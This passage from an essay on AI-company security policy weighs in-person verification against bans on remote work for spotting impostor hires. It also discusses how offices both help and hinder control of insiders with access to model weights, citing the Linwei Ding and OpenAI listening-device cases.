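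Requiring one in-person visit forces an impostor to find someone who will show up with matching documents. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, the nail salon worker who rented out his name, could have made that visit. A ban on remote work would stop a scheme like his, because he could not have spent a year writing software in an office.

Suppose the visit stops 80% of impostors and the ban stops 95%, but the ban costs $10,000 more per hire in relocation, office space and lost candidates. If an impostor would cause a $5 million loss, stopping the additional 15% is worth the money only when more than one hire in 75 is an impostor, and a company with that many impostors has a problem that the ban won't fix. If the loss would be $100 million, the ban is worthwhile above one in 1,500. On these numbers, a visit suits most jobs that give access to anything valuable, and only the few jobs where an impostor could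 do the most damage justify the ban.

Video checks alone are defensible for a contractor who rates fixed batches of text and has no other access, but they are a poor choice for anyone who can access source code.

### Whether the most sensitive jobs belong in an office

The impostor calculation leaves out the other reason for an office rule, which is control over genuine employees. In an office, colleagues can see who is at the keyboard, guards can stop visitors, and the company can keep phones out of a room where people work on model weights.

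The Washington Times (2024) reported on an investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies and had spoken to insiders at several leading AI companies. Gladstone said staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work and ran experiments on AI models without proper supervision. The account is more than two years old and rests on anonymous sources, and Gladstone didn't name the companies. The staff presumably already had desks at the office, so requiring them to come in wouldn't have helped unless the company also controlled what could leave on a laptop.

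Servers that block large transfers keep model weights off home computers, where they shouldn't be, wherever the engineer works. This protection doesn't require ending remote work, though people often argue that it does. Working in an office adds more limited security by making it harder to hand a login to somebody else or film a screen unnoticed. That probably justifies requiring office work for an engineer who can move or change the weights, but it doesn't for one who writes documentation about the training system.

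Offices also give insiders opportunities. Linwei Ding, whom the Justice Department charged with taking Google's AI secrets, had a Google badge and a colleague willing to scan it for him. The OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room hasn't been convicted of anything, but bugging the room from home would have been hard. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI says it has no indication that he took model weights, source code or customer data.

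The same case also shows how an office can help a company catch an insider. After staff found the recorder, the company put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed the engineer coming back and checking behind the television. He was arrested within about ten days of the discovery. Google, by comparison, took about 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. The two cases differ in too many ways to prove much, but a colleague can at least find a physical device by chance.

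Having fewer candidates to choose from hurts security as well as research. A company that rejects everyone who can't move to San Francisco may turn away the engineer who would have built its access controls. And if women and highly skilled staff leave at higher rates after a strict return-to-office order, as Ding and colleagues found, the company loses people who know its systems and has to give their access to strangers.

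People are also more likely to evade rules they resent. If employees ignore office orders as widely as Bloom's data suggest, a rule for engineers with weight access could fail too. An engineer might ask a colleague to scan their badge, or copy files to a personal computer to finish work on a Sunday. A manager who can't fill a vacancy might grant an exception that never ends. The company would then have paid for an office rule while wrongly believing it was protected, which may be worse than knowing it isn't.

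An on-site requirement is easier to enforce if it applies to specific tasks rather than to specific employees. The company can set its servers to reject any operation on the weights that doesn't come from a particular room, so enforcement doesn't depend on badge records. If 50 of 1,000 employees ever need that room, the other 950 can keep their current arrangements, and the 50 can still answer email from home.

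A company that restricts weight access to its premises needs a plan for days when they are closed. TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home* reported that in 2026 Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days because its security guards might strike. Most employees could take their laptops home, but a company with such a rule has to decide beforehand whether work on the weights stops or moves to another guarded office. If it opens remote access instead, it does so when nobody is watching the building, and it has to remember to close that access afterward. Anthropic's guards worked for a contractor, and a company that relies on contract guards also has to know who they are.
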